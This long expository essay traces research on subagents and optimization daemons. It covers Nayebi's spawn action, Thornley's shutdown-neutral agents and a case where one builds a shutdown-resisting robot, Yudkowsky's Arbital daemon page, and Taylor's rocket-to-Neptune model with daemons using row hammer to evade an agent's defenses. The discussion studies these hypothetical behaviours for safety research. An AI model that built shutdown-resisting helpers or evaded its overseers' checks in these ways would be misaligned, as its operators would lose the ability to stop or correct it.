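In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) modeled an agent that creates new agents through an explicit "spawn" action, and defined this action so that every new agent receives its creator's values. Those values are five separate utility functions for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the others.

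The definition guarantees obedient descendants only if the builder copies its values into them. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker may have altered will ever violate the requirements, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. Armstrong's difficulty could also return if an agent built a helper out of ordinary commands without using the spawn action. A person would still have to approve each command, so safety would depend partly on whether that person recognized that the commands together would create a helper.

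### How hard it is to build a helper

These arguments assume that an AI can build a useful helper, which a commenter on Armstrong's post doubted. The commenter argued that people working on AI are also trying to create subagents and are finding it very hard, and that making subagents that follow people's goals is harder still. The commenter concluded that humans prove a mind can be very powerful and still be unable to make subagents.

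Armstrong replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy their brains and freely modify the copies. The commenter then suggested keeping the AI away from its own source code, perhaps by running it on specialized hardware. Armstrong thought this only added another point of failure, because the AI might learn about itself by watching how it runs, and a world with one AI will have plenty of tools for building others.

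A decade later, Thornley (2025) turned the same difficulty into an argument for safety. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent has preferences between futures that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but it chooses at random between futures of different lengths. With some further conditions, it will never sacrifice anything to make shutdown come earlier or later, a property Thornley calls neutrality. Resisting shutdown almost always takes time or energy that the agent could use for its goal, so a neutral agent almost never interferes with the shutdown button.

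Neutrality applies to the agent's own shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips might still build other agents to help make them, and those might resist shutdown. Thornley acknowledged this concern but thought the ease of copying would help, because a perfect copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make an equally capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face its own alignment problem in getting the helper to do what it wants. He added that people could more easily watch for and train against the creation of such agents than every possible kind of resistance to shutdown.

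Copying preserves a restriction only if the restriction is part of what the agent copies. A neutral agent's lack of preference about shutdown carries over because it is in the agent's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A box or a cap on computing time is part of the agent's surroundings, so it does not restrict an exact copy running elsewhere. The argument is also weaker for helpers that are not modified copies. The software for the heavy machinery in *Corrigibility* can be much less capable than the agent that writes it, and Armstrong's reply suggests that an agent could use other people's tools to build something more powerful.

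Thornley also described a case in which a neutral agent chooses to build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf. The agent makes money for its user, and a coin toss will affect its prospects. Before the toss, it can build the robot, which will resist shutdown if the toss goes well. Among the futures in which the agent runs for longer, the robot raises the share with high earnings from about 17 to 44 percent, and average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33. In the futures with early shutdown, the robot makes no difference. A neutral agent compares earnings separately for each length of run and ignores how likely each length is, so it builds the robot.

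Soares and colleagues had found a similar flaw in utility indifference, under which an agent builds a small arm to press its own button if a coin lands badly. Thornley expected such cases to cause few problems in practice, partly because they require an agent that can commit itself, or another agent it controls, to a course of action in advance. But an agent that can build a reliable subagent meets this requirement.

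In *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents with this training were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown happened, even in environments unlike those they had trained in. This is evidence that training can make an agent neutral about its own shutdown, but it doesn't show what sort of helpers such an agent would build.

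In *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), Rubi Hudson had argued for reducing corrigibility to a bare minimum and trying to solve that, and Thornley cited Hudson's reasons for concentrating on shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad also set aside the question of whether shutdown still works as a system creates successors. He objected instead that neutrality reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent chooses between the short and the long game at random, however many coins the extra time would bring.

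Thorstad also questioned whether the drawback is necessary. An agent's goals may include respect for what people want, and a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cared about this would have a reason to comply and, by the same reasoning, to give its helpers a stop function, even at some sacrifice. But Thornley intended neutrality for cases in which training has failed to produce an agent that reliably cares about what people want. The operators would then have to rely on the agent finding it too difficult or too resource-intensive to build a helper that resists shutdown, or on noticing the attempt.

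## Arbital's page on optimization daemons, 2016

Yudkowsky's *Optimization daemons*, an Arbital page of a few hundred words, concerns optimizers that nobody meant to build, whereas Armstrong's cases all involve helpers that an agent builds on purpose. The page also gives a reason why an internal planner would work toward a different goal from the search that produced it, which Bostrom's account of such planners did not.

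Arbital's *By Likes*, an index of the site's pages, lists the page under Yudkowsky's name. LessWrong's wiki also credits him and gives the page's date as "probably in 2016". That is a reasonable guess, because Arbital began in 2015 and Jessica Taylor of MIRI published the first of two posts about daemons on 11 February 2017.

### The definition and the argument

When heavy optimization pressure turns a system into an optimizer, Yudkowsky proposed calling the new optimizer a "daemon" of the previous system. His examples show that "the previous system" meant the process that did the optimizing. He was most concerned about daemons that are powerful, more powerful than that process, or misaligned with it, but his definition requires none of these. If the delivery firm's search found a planner that minimized lateness, exactly as the firm wanted, the planner would still be a daemon of the search.

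The argument has three premises:

1. Enough optimization pressure on a sufficiently general system can turn it into an optimizer.
2. The new optimizer's goal only has to correlate with the selection criterion while selection is going on.
3. The correlation can break when the optimizer's abilities or surroundings change.

It follows that heavy optimization can produce something very good at achieving a goal other than the one the process selected for. All three premises are about what can happen, and Yudkowsky did not estimate how often it would happen.

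In the example of the firm's van, a change in the planner's abilities could break the correlation. Suppose the search selected the planner that minimizes idling, and at first this planner controls only the order of the stops. The van has to visit every address, so the planner can reduce idling only by choosing a sensible order, which also keeps parcels from arriving late. A year later, the firm lets it choose the roads as well. The planner still has the same goal, but it can now achieve it better by keeping the van on a ring road with no traffic lights all day, where the van never stops and delivers no parcels.

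### Humans as daemons of natural selection

Natural selection optimizes DNA for building organisms that copy the DNA. Yudkowsky wrote that in one case this optimization was strong enough to produce DNA that specified a brain capable of consequentialist reasoning. Selection favored such brains because the goals they pursued at first correlated well with reproduction. Someone who liked sweet food and planned how to get it would find ripe fruit and be more likely to survive and have children, even if having children was not their goal.

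Further selection led brains to create and share ideas. In Yudkowsky's account, their abilities then grew so quickly that their whole situation changed, and pursuing their own goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA. People can now satisfy a taste for sugar with soft drinks, or sexual desire without having children, as Dai had pointed out in 2003.

Dai's explanation also centered on shared ideas, but he thought they caused harm by changing what people wanted. In Yudkowsky's account, people can keep wanting the same things while becoming much better at getting them.

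Elsewhere on Arbital, Yudkowsky used the term "context disaster" for the general problem of a system that behaves well in one context, such as training, but not in another, such as deployment after it has become smarter. According to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, the current term would be "misgeneralization". A context disaster can happen without a daemon, since a simple rule of thumb can also fail in a new situation. A daemon is more worrying because it can still use its abilities in the new situation to pursue the wrong goal.

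The human case shows that a process with no foresight can produce an optimizer whose goals differ from the criterion the process selects for. It is weaker evidence about how much optimization pressure this takes, because every living species has a long history of selection and, by Yudkowsky's account, only one developed minds of this kind.

### The daemon that wanted something like RAM

Yudkowsky's other example involves an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. The AGI heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. A daemon suddenly emerges from that system and takes over the AGI. The daemon's goal is to maximize something that previously correlated with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory.

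The example is one sentence long and leaves out the mechanism, but one can imagine how it might work. Suppose the AGI is searching for a better program to manage its memory. It tries many candidates and scores each by how much RAM is actually available while that candidate runs. Every candidate keeps a table that marks each block of memory as free or in use, and these tables are accurate throughout the tests. One candidate is a planner whose goal is to have as many entries as possible marked "free". It frees a lot of memory and scores well, so the AGI adopts it. If the planner later gains the ability to change the table's format, it can get far more "free" entries by making the table longer, even though a longer table uses up memory.

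It is less clear how the daemon would get from managing memory to controlling the AGI. Natural selection is a poor guide here because it can't detect what it has produced, whereas an AGI that experiments on its own parts might notice a planner among them and remove it. A reader who left notes on Arbital wondered how often a daemon would be more intelligent than the system that produced it, and had conflicting intuitions. Human evolution can't settle this question, because natural selection has no intelligence to compare with a brain's.

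### Why humane humans are no comfort

Human evolution could be a reason for optimism about daemons. Natural selection has no goal of reducing suffering, yet it produced people who rescue strangers and nurse injured animals. An AGI's daemons might likewise turn out kinder than the process that made them.

Yudkowsky granted that humans are "more humane than natural selection" but denied that this gives an AGI's daemons a significant probability of being humane. He wrote that readers might need to stare at the orthogonality thesis until they found this intuitive. If a capable optimizer can have almost any goal, its capability does not make it kind. Its goal depends on what went along with a high score during selection. For human ancestors, who raised helpless children and lived in groups, that included caring about others. The memory manager's tests had nothing to do with kindness, and what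 went along with a high score was the number of "free" entries in a table.

Humans are also biased judges of whether the appearance of human minds was a good outcome. Yudkowsky called it wonderful "from a human standpoint", but not from the standpoint of genetic fitness, or of anyone who wanted stable and well-understood optimization. Humans approve of human values partly because they hold them, and a daemon that loves entries marked "free" would presumably approve of its own values too.

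The orthogonality thesis allows humane daemons as well as inhumane ones, so the argument also depends on what the search rewards. It is strongest when the search has nothing to do with people, as in the search for a memory manager, and weaker when the search selects programs for treating people well. In the latter case, kindness could correlate with the score, but so could a desire to appear kind.

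### Four ways to be safe

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever there is any kind of optimization pressure. This requirement applies to the search that trains an AI and to every search the finished AI runs. It is demanding because a single unprotected search could produce a daemon.

Optimization pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, but people would also have to know this reliably. Yudkowsky thought the pressure seemed weak enough in all systems of the time, though he did not claim that people knew this reliably. His judgment does not cover today's much more capable systems.

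It is hard to know whether a search will produce a planner. Suppose one in a trillion candidate programs is a planner. A search that tries a million candidates at random has about one chance in a million of finding one. But most useful searches keep the best candidates and vary them, so they may reach a planner through many small improvements that each raise the score. Natural selection produced brains this way. The number of candidates tried therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits doesn't either, because it depends on how good the result is, and a clever rule of thumb can score as well as a planner.

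More pressure can make things worse because, if planning earns a higher score than any rule of thumb, a stricter test makes the winner more likely to be a planner. The stricter test eliminates planners whose goals lower their scores during the test, but not a planner whose goal departs from the criterion only under other conditions.

If a search covers a range of candidates too narrow to contain a daemon, it can optimize as hard as possible without producing one. Yudkowsky specified that what the search optimizes should not be Turing-complete (able in principle to run any program) or similarly general. His example was a neural network, which consists of simple units called neurons with adjustable connections between them. He thought that a network with three layers and less than a trillion neurons would probably not produce a daemon, no matter how hard anyone optimized it, as long as it was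 non-recurrent, meaning that signals pass through once and never loop back.

Such a network has only a few steps in which to predict outcomes, compare them and choose. But each layer can do many things at once, and a wide enough network can closely approximate a very large class of functions, possibly including the choices a planner would make. This may be why Yudkowsky limited the number of neurons and still wrote "probably".

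Ruling out Turing-completeness is not enough, because a program that must stop after a million steps isn't Turing-complete but can still compare thousands of delivery schedules and choose the best. Developers would have to show that none of the remaining candidates can plan, which is much harder than showing that some programs have been excluded.

A restriction can also disappear after the search ends. If someone lets a three-layer network write notes, read them and run again, the network is no longer limited to three layers of computation. Modern language models have many more layers and also reread their own output, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't cover them. Developers also have a strong reason to give up narrow programs, as the delivery firm did when it wanted one that could handle any day's orders.

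Under Yudkowsky's condition, an AI would need to understand optimization, and the problem of daemons, well enough to reliably avoid creating reasoning mechanisms outside itself. Armstrong had failed to find a definition of a subagent that would support a ban. Yudkowsky's condition doesn't rely on a fixed definition, but programmers would still need some way to tell whether the AI had understood.

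He warned against replacing that understanding with a rule that excludes one particular type of daemon, because the AI might choose the closest thing the rule permits. He called this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. In the example on LessWrong, a smart consequentialist that is forbidden to commit murder finds the next best thing that nobody thought to disallow. A rule might also forbid the firm's scheduling agent from running any program that compares schedules. The agent could still compare them using programs that each comply with the rule, by running a thousand small programs that each calculate the late minutes for one schedule and another that finds the smallest number in a list.

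The phrase "outside the AI" also makes the condition too narrow. The daemon in the RAM example comes from an internal system, so an AI could meet the condition as worded and still lose control to that daemon. Yudkowsky may have counted any separate reasoner as outside the AI, wherever it ran.

**Subagents that inherit every safety property.** Under the remaining condition, the AI creates only reasoning subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has a low impact on the world, optimizes softly, lets people abort its actions, and works on Tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines these as goals of limited scope that a bounded amount of effort can achieve. According to the page, building an AI for such goals, rather than one that pursues long-term goals by itself, might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".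 One reason is that an AI needs only limited powers to carry out limited orders, an advantage it would lose by creating a subagent without the same limits.

In Yudkowsky's example, the subagents are low-impact, like the original AI. They work only on the current task, and the AI's shutdown button stops them too. They also must not optimize too hard "in conjunction with the original AI", so the AI can't divide an enormous effort among a hundred subagents that each seem modest.

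The condition describes what the subagents should be like, but not how to make an AI want to build them that way. Soares and colleagues had already shown how an agent with a shutdown button could have a reason to leave the button out of its helpers. Low impact and mild optimization were also open problems, and an AI can't pass on a property that nobody knows how to give it. If the AI finds its subagents by searching through candidate programs, it also has to know which goals and properties the selected program actually has.

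### What protects an AI's own training

An AI might avoid daemons and pass on its safety properties when it makes something, but neither measure can protect the training that produces the AI in the first place. The search that trains a program compares scores, so it can't recognize daemons, and it has no goals or safety properties for the program to inherit. Programmers who train a general program therefore have only two of the protections on Yudkowsky's list, weak pressure and a narrow range of candidates, and the more general the program has to be, the harder it is to keep the range narrow.

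All four conditions are meant to stop daemons from appearing. Yudkowsky did not include finding and removing a daemon afterward, although people who could see what a trained program was doing might be able to do this. His preference for prevention fits his non-adversarial principle. According to Arbital's summary of the principle, people building an AGI should never create a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.

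### Will powerful agents be highly optimized?

Weak pressure is a useful protection only if it can produce the AI systems that people are worried about. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) argued in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that it probably can't, because an agent with enough cognitive power to affect whether humanity survives will have undergone strong and general optimization. Yudkowsky gave this claim a probability of 75 percent.

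Arbital gave two arguments that powerful agents will be highly optimized, either of which would be enough. First, the practical ways of creating a powerful agent tend to involve strong, general optimization, so most powerful agents will already have undergone a lot of it. Second, an agent that becomes powerful by some other route will then optimize itself. Bostrom had given a reason to expect this when he listed improving one's own thinking among the convergent instrumental goals.

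The claim would be false for an agent to which neither argument applied. Yudkowsky and alexei gave the example of an AI that becomes powerful because people run known algorithms on a lot of computing power, and that somehow can't modify itself or create subagents in its environment. They thought self-optimization would be the harder of the two to rule out, because preventing it would take more corrigibility or more control over the AI's capabilities.

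The 75 percent is the chance that at least one of the arguments is right, so Yudkowsky can't consistently have given either of them more than 75 percent. Two independent arguments, each with a 50 percent chance of being right, would give exactly that figure, although these two are unlikely to be independent. That leaves a 25 percent chance that neither argument holds for a powerful agent, which is a lot of doubt about a claim that supports so much of the worry about daemons.

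It is also unclear what the probability refers to. A reader who left notes on Arbital wondered whether "strong" meant consistent selection for one trait over many generations, and whether "general" meant selection along many dimensions or selection for being a general optimizer. The reader also doubted that every powerful agent would qualify, and suggested an AI with deliberately limited abilities as a possible exception.

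Even the AI built from known algorithms is a questionable counterexample. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is known and also highly optimized for that job. If optimization by human designers counts, such an AI is highly optimized too, and the claim becomes almost trivially true.

The risk of daemons depends on whether people or an automatic search did the optimizing. People designed Dijkstra's algorithm and can explain each step, so they know it contains no planner with another goal. They can't be sure of this with a program that an automatic search selected for its score. An AI built from understood algorithms could therefore be highly optimized without the danger Yudkowsky described, at least until it began running its own searches.

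If the claim is true because training applies strong pressure, developers can't rely on weak pressure and have to show that the range of candidates contains no daemons. If it is true because powerful agents optimize themselves, an agent's understanding of daemons could also protect it. Whether the agent would use that understanding depends on how well it can already recognize an optimizer among its own parts and whether it has a reason to care.

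## Whether an ideal agent would have daemons, 2017

In February 2017 Jessica Taylor asked whether daemons would be a problem even for an idealized agent, roughly one that makes the best possible use of everything it has worked out. If such an agent had no daemons, then daemons would come from crude methods, and a better theory of reasoning might get rid of them. Otherwise, better reasoning alone would not remove the danger.

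Taylor changed her answer within two weeks, according to the dates LessWrong's wiki gives for her two posts. In the first, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), she argued that an optimizer inside an ideal agent should have no way to manipulate the agent. In the second, she concluded that the most efficient agents would probably have daemons and would have to defend themselves. She gave Christiano much of the credit for the original argument and said she was mostly restating his comments.

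### A rocket to Neptune

Taylor imagined an agent that wants to design a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens have different values, but they may still have good reason to supply a working design if sending a rocket to Neptune would serve their own goals. The danger is that the design could be "treacherous", meaning that the rocket reaches Neptune but serves the aliens' values more than the agent's. For example, it might carry robots programmed to pursue the aliens' goals.

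Taylor thought humans might do something similar to asking aliens to design a rocket, even though that seems a strange way to design one. If people had powerful enough computers, the easiest way for them to solve hard mathematical problems might be to create an AGI that doesn't share their goals. They could search for a program that solves such problems even if they didn't know how to solve them themselves.

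The aliens don't quite fit Arbital's definition of a daemon, because the agent simulates them on purpose. But a daemon inside a rocket-designing program would put the agent in the same position, with a design made by an optimizer whose goals differ from the agent's.

Taylor was puzzled by what the agent knows. The aliens are only a calculation the agent is running, so she asked why it should get a better rocket by thinking about how someone else thinks about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

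### The model

Taylor turned the story into a small formal model. The formulas are missing from stored copies of her post, so the symbols and the utility function weights here are reconstructed from her prose description.

Call the agent A and the aliens B. A rocket design R is a string of ones and zeros. S(R) measures how successful the rocket is at reaching Neptune, and T(R) measures how treacherous it is. The utility functions might be:

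U_A(R) = S(R) − ½ T(R)

U_B(R) = S(R) + T(R)

Taylor specified that A cares more about getting a successful rocket than about avoiding a treacherous one. Any weight between 0 and 1 would express this as well as ½ does. In this version, B wants the rocket to work and to be treacherous.

A and B have different information. A observes a string X, and B observes a string Y. Both strings are logical facts, which follow from definitions just as the billionth digit of pi does. An agent can be uncertain about such a fact until it does the calculation. The model then has three steps:

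1. B observes Y and computes a message, M.
2. A learns M by simulating B.
3. A uses X and M to choose a rocket design.

If A can observe Y too, it should ignore the message and choose whichever design has the highest expected utility for A, given X and Y. B then can't manipulate A, because B's influence comes entirely from knowing something that A doesn't.

To show how this could hurt A, Taylor used a hash function, which turns any string into another string that looks random. For a good hash function, nobody knows a faster way to find an input with a particular kind of output than to keep trying inputs. Her example has these conditions:

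- S(R) is 1 if the hash of R starts with 100 zeros, and 0 otherwise.
- T(R) is the first bit of R, so a design that starts with 1 is treacherous.
- X contains no information.
- Y is a pair of successful designs, R₁ and R₂, the first such pair in dictionary order. R₁ starts with 0 and R₂ starts with 1.

Each bit of a hash has an even chance of being 0, so a random design has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding. Finding one that works takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ tries. A computer that tested a billion billion designs a second would need about 40,000 years. But checking a design that someone else has found takes only one try.

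| Design | Success | Treachery | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R₂ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| A's own guess, starting with 0 | almost certainly 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

B sends R₂. A checks that its hash starts with 100 zeros and accepts it, because half a unit of utility is better than almost none. A therefore ends up with a rocket that works but is treacherous.

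In this example, A can read the first bit of R₂ and see that the design is treacherous, so B does not deceive A. But A can't fix the design by changing that bit to 0, because the altered string would have an unrelated hash and would again have only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of success. With a real rocket, A would probably be worse off, because hidden robots are harder to spot than the first bit of a string.

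Taylor's result assumes that both agents use causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action with the best expected consequences and treats anything the action can't affect as fixed. Once A has the message, it would gain nothing by refusing R₂. If A could commit to refusing every design that starts with 1, and B knew this, B would do better to send R₁. But B could also commit to sending only R₂. Under a different decision theory, the exchange would become a negotiation, and A might still not get R₁.

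### Learning what the aliens know

Taylor thought it "pretty weird" that an idealized agent would be unable to observe Y when B can. A is running the simulation, so if B works out the two designs, A's own computer has computed them. In principle, A should therefore be able to learn every logical fact that B knows. She compared this to informed oversight, Christiano's problem of giving an overseer access to the knowledge of the system it judges. Once A knows what B knows, it can ignore the message and build R₁.

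In the hash example, A might do this by searching the computer's memory. If the simulation leaves a trillion strings there, A can hash all of them, which is almost no work compared with 2¹⁰⁰ tries, and keep the one that starts with 0 and has a hash starting with 100 zeros. This works as long as B has stored R₁ in a form A can recognize. If B has scrambled it, A must understand B's program well enough to unscramble it.

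The remedy also depends on B having found R₁. In Taylor's model B knows both designs, but aliens who wanted a treacherous rocket might only search strings that start with 1. A could then learn every fact B had computed and still have only R₂. To get R₁, A would have to run another search with B's method, which would take about as long as B's search. An ideal agent would presumably have used that method from the start and never have simulated anyone. To do that, it has to learn how the aliens think as well as what they have concluded.

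Taylor pointed out that a real algorithm, MIRI's logical inductor, already has a version of this problem. It estimates the probability of mathematical statements by running a market in which programs called traders bet on them. Some traders' bets reflect facts about computations before the logical inductor has taken those facts into account. At first, it can do so only through the trades, which serve as messages, as M does in the model. Taylor did not regard logical inductors as idealized agents.

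She thought it might be possible to design an algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no subagent could know anything the whole system did not. In her view, this would be impossible mainly if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to reason about some facts unrelated to those agents, and the system also could not learn directly from those agents' thoughts.

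Taylor said this would be "an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis". Under the strong form of the thesis, an agent's goal need not make it less capable. But suppose the best way to design rockets is to simulate minds with certain values, and no agent can use those minds' knowledge without giving their values some influence. Then only agents that already have those values can get good rockets without giving anything up. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano took up her idea of extracting a daemon's knowledge when he asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon.

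### Whether the knowledge costs too much to extract

In the comments on Taylor's post, one reader described an ideal agent that would have reason to distrust part of its own reasoning. The agent has limited time, and its reliable method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n. It also has a fast method that it only partly understands, which takes n² steps and gives nearly the same answers, with a bias of unknown size. When n is 50, the reliable method takes about 1.1 quadrillion steps and the fast one takes 2,500. The agent might have to use the fast method and treat it as another agent that is presumably hostile and knows things the ideal agent does not.

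Someone replied that it would still be strange for the fast method to encode logical facts that the agent didn't know. They argued that the agent must have some reason to believe that this method approximates the slow one, and that this reason would probably let the agent learn the facts too.

How convincing this is depends on why the agent trusts the fast method. If the agent has a proof that the method works, the proof may show what the method is doing. But the agent may only know that both methods gave the same answers on small problems, where it had time to run both. It can infer very little from this about how the fast method finds its answers, and a search selects a daemon on the same sort of evidence.

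The reader agreed that the agent could probably learn the facts but warned that this might take a "similarly unreasonable" amount of time. A logical inductor that extracted everything its traders knew might therefore not run efficiently. The reader had only a vague intuition about why, and compared the problem to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The rocket model also relies on a large gap between finding a design and checking one.

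The comparison is imperfect because P versus NP is about solving a problem from scratch, while A already has a complete record of a calculation that found the answer. Reading the answer out of that record could be much easier than finding it again, but nobody in the discussion showed whether it would be easy or hard. Still, the exchange moved the question from what an agent could learn in principle to what it could learn with limited resources.

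### Why an efficient agent would need an immune system

Taylor's second post is about agents that make the most efficient use of limited resources. She developed its ideas in conversations with several people, including Christiano. She still thought that an agent could sometimes learn everything its subagents knew, but no longer thought it always could. She concluded that maximally efficient agents would have daemons and would spend some of their resources on an "immune system" to control the daemons.

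One source of trouble she mentioned was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which estimates probabilities from many random samples. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples, and an agent that required zero error would never finish. An efficient agent therefore stops early and accepts that some of its estimates will be wrong, and some of those errors may corrupt a subagent.

Taylor suggested picturing the agent as a tree, with its main goal at the top, subagents with narrower goals on the next level, their own subagents below them, and so on. For the delivery firm, the main goal might be punctuality. One subagent would choose the order of the stops, and one of its own subagents would estimate how long a customer takes to answer the door. Each level adds another chance for a goal to become corrupted and produce a daemon. If that chance were 1 percent at each level, a subagent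 ten levels down would have about a 10 percent chance of working toward a corrupted goal.

Taylor used "daemon" more broadly here than Arbital had. A daemon in this tree can start as a subagent that the agent created deliberately, with a goal that was passed down incorrectly.

Taylor thought at least one defense would be compatible with maximal efficiency. If daemons take over an AI system, they will need defenses of their own, or other daemons will take over from them. Unless this continues forever, the process eventually reaches an agent whose defenses work. She acknowledged that the argument was not very formal.

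She compared the problem to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then can't gather food, and the cancer would need defenses against further cancers. Any animal that lived as whales do, whatever it valued, would have to spend resources on preventing cancer. Cancer therefore doesn't put whales at a disadvantage compared with such an animal.

The argument is reassuring about competition between AIs. If an AI and a rival with a different goal both have to protect their goals from daemons, the AI won't lose merely because of the resources this takes. The argument is less reassuring about any particular AI, because the agent whose defenses finally work could be a daemon that has already replaced the original goal. The argument also suggests that good defenses don't take too many resources, but it doesn't explain how to build them.

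The comparison with cancer is also too optimistic in one respect, because cancer cells can't run a whale and so die when it does. A daemon that can plan might keep the whole system running and use it for its own goal, as in Arbital's example of the daemon that took over an AGI, and it would stay in control until another daemon replaced it.

### An agent that ignores its own hardware

An immune system protects an agent only against the attacks it was built to counter. Taylor showed why this matters for an agent with what she called platonic goals, meaning that it cares only about a world of pure logic. Suppose the agent's goal is to maximize utility inside an idealized computer that follows its instructions perfectly, but the agent runs on a physical computer that does not.

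Her example of a hardware weakness was the row hammer attack, in which a program repeatedly reads one row of memory cells until the electrical disturbance changes bits in a neighboring row that the program has no permission to change. This can't happen in the idealized computer, so the agent will guard against subagents corrupted by MCMC errors, but not against those subagents using row hammer.

Taylor noted that platonic goals have other problems, and that her example is not entirely realistic. Most efficient ways of reasoning about logic, including logical inductors, also learn from experience, so they might discover faults in the hardware. Her main point was that people should expect some effects of hardware faults to be adversarial, because although a random fault is as likely to hurt a daemon as to help it, a daemon that can cause faults will cause the ones that help it.

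The same weakness would affect any agent whose goal is about something other than its designers' world. Taylor suggested that low impact might help. If people can't specify the physical world well enough to give an agent goals about it, they could perhaps make an agent that aims to have little effect on any world, including theirs.

### What defense costs at every level

Taylor also considered giving up some efficiency for better protection, but anyone proposing this would have to show that it wouldn't cripple the agent. She explained the difficulty by comparing the agent to human society. Suppose the world spends 10 percent more on security so that no nation can take it over. Each nation then spends 10 percent more to protect itself from its cities, each city does the same to protect itself from individuals, and so on down to the tiny structures inside cells. Total spending on security would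 rise by far more than 10 percent.

If each level adds 10 percent to a total that already includes the resources spent protecting the level below, the increases compound. The total becomes about 2.6 times as large over 10 levels and about 117 times as large over 50. If each level instead added 10 percent of the original amount, the total would only double over 10 levels and become six times as large over 50.

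In both cases, the slowdown depends on how many levels the agent has. An agent that always runs three times slower than an unprotected one can catch up with three times as much computing power. But if protection slows a larger agent down more, no fixed amount of extra computing power makes up for it. Taylor was not sure how realistic this "fractal" picture was, but she thought it plausible enough to hinder a formal analysis of AI alignment.

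But the number of levels would grow much more slowly than the agent. If each subagent has ten subagents, ten levels give ten billion at the bottom, and fifty levels give 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. If each has only two, fifty levels still give about a quadrillion. The 10 percent figure is an illustration, but with any similar figure the effect would be much more of a problem for a theory that has to cover agents of every size than for the first powerful AI.

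### Daemons all the way down

In arguing that an agent would have enough resources to defend itself against daemons, Taylor assumed that the series of takeovers eventually ends. A commenter on her second post thought it relatively plausible that the series never ends and is "daemons all the way down". An agent that began as a daemon might accept the risk, because it would lose some value when its own daemons overtook it but would gain as much on average by overtaking others.

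Such an agent would mainly have to worry about daemons that broke this pattern by building immune systems, because they could take over their parents without being vulnerable themselves. If this worked, the series would end with them, as Taylor expected. But the commenter thought that strong enough competition inside the agent would defeat them, presumably because an immune system takes resources that their rivals could spend on competing.

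The commenter concluded that if immune systems also needed resources that grew with the logarithm of an agent's complexity, the orthogonality thesis would probably be false. An agent that kept its original goal would have to spend these resources, while one that let its daemons replace the goal would not. The most efficient agents would therefore end up with a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have. Human values would have little weight in it, and the people who built an agent could not directly change that by giving it a better goal at the start.

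Humans might still be able to influence the result indirectly by coordinating and refusing to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent until they had confirmed that the values it would end up with would give them enough in return. The commenter found this sort of trade "radically confusing" and thought humans were unlikely to work it out.

The agent's values might not keep changing in practice. The commenter compared the agent to a hyperbolic discounter, who gives extra weight to immediate rewards. Such a person may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and so will change plans as the date approaches. After thinking about this, the person may settle on a consistent policy. Similarly, the daemons might foresee that they would keep replacing one another and agree on a compromise.

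The commenter was probably Paul Christiano, although the evidence is indirect. The commenter recalls giving by far the lowest probability in an Arbital poll on the orthogonality thesis a few years earlier. Christiano (2015) had written on Arbital that the voters' confidence surprised him, and that a probability of 99 percent was "clearly crazy" if the thesis was about efficient agents.

In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky proposed calling the thesis true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had a stricter standard in mind, by which the paperclip maximizer's relative efficiency must approach 100 percent as agents become more sophisticated. Even with a threshold of 50 percent, he would have called the thesis only "very likely".

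An immune system that needed steadily more resources would fail both standards if rivals could do without one. A single level of protection that increased resource use by 10 percent would already reduce efficiency to 91 percent.

One of Yudkowsky's guesses at what Christiano had in mind was that no efficient optimizer with a single goal could be very large or improve itself, because the problem of keeping its goal stable might have no solution in the limit. Christiano said this roughly described some of what he was imagining. Yudkowsky's guess is close to the later argument about daemons, in which an agent becomes too large to keep all its parts working toward one goal.

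Christiano thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited resources could probably have any goal, which doesn't cover efficiency. Taylor's two posts draw the same distinction. An ideal agent could learn everything its subagents know, but an efficient one may lack the resources to do so.

Christiano also estimated how much a small disadvantage would matter. He imagined two projects competing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. Each project's productivity varied randomly, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project with a 5 percent disadvantage would still win about 48 percent of the time. He called a loss of this size regrettable but far from catastrophic, and thought a little coordination might avoid it.

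In the same model, a project that ran 2.6 times slower than its rival would win about one time in six, and one that ran 117 times slower would win less than one time in a million. These numbers apply only if the rival can do without an immune system. If every efficient agent needs one, as Taylor's comparison with whales suggests, it slows both projects and gives neither an advantage.

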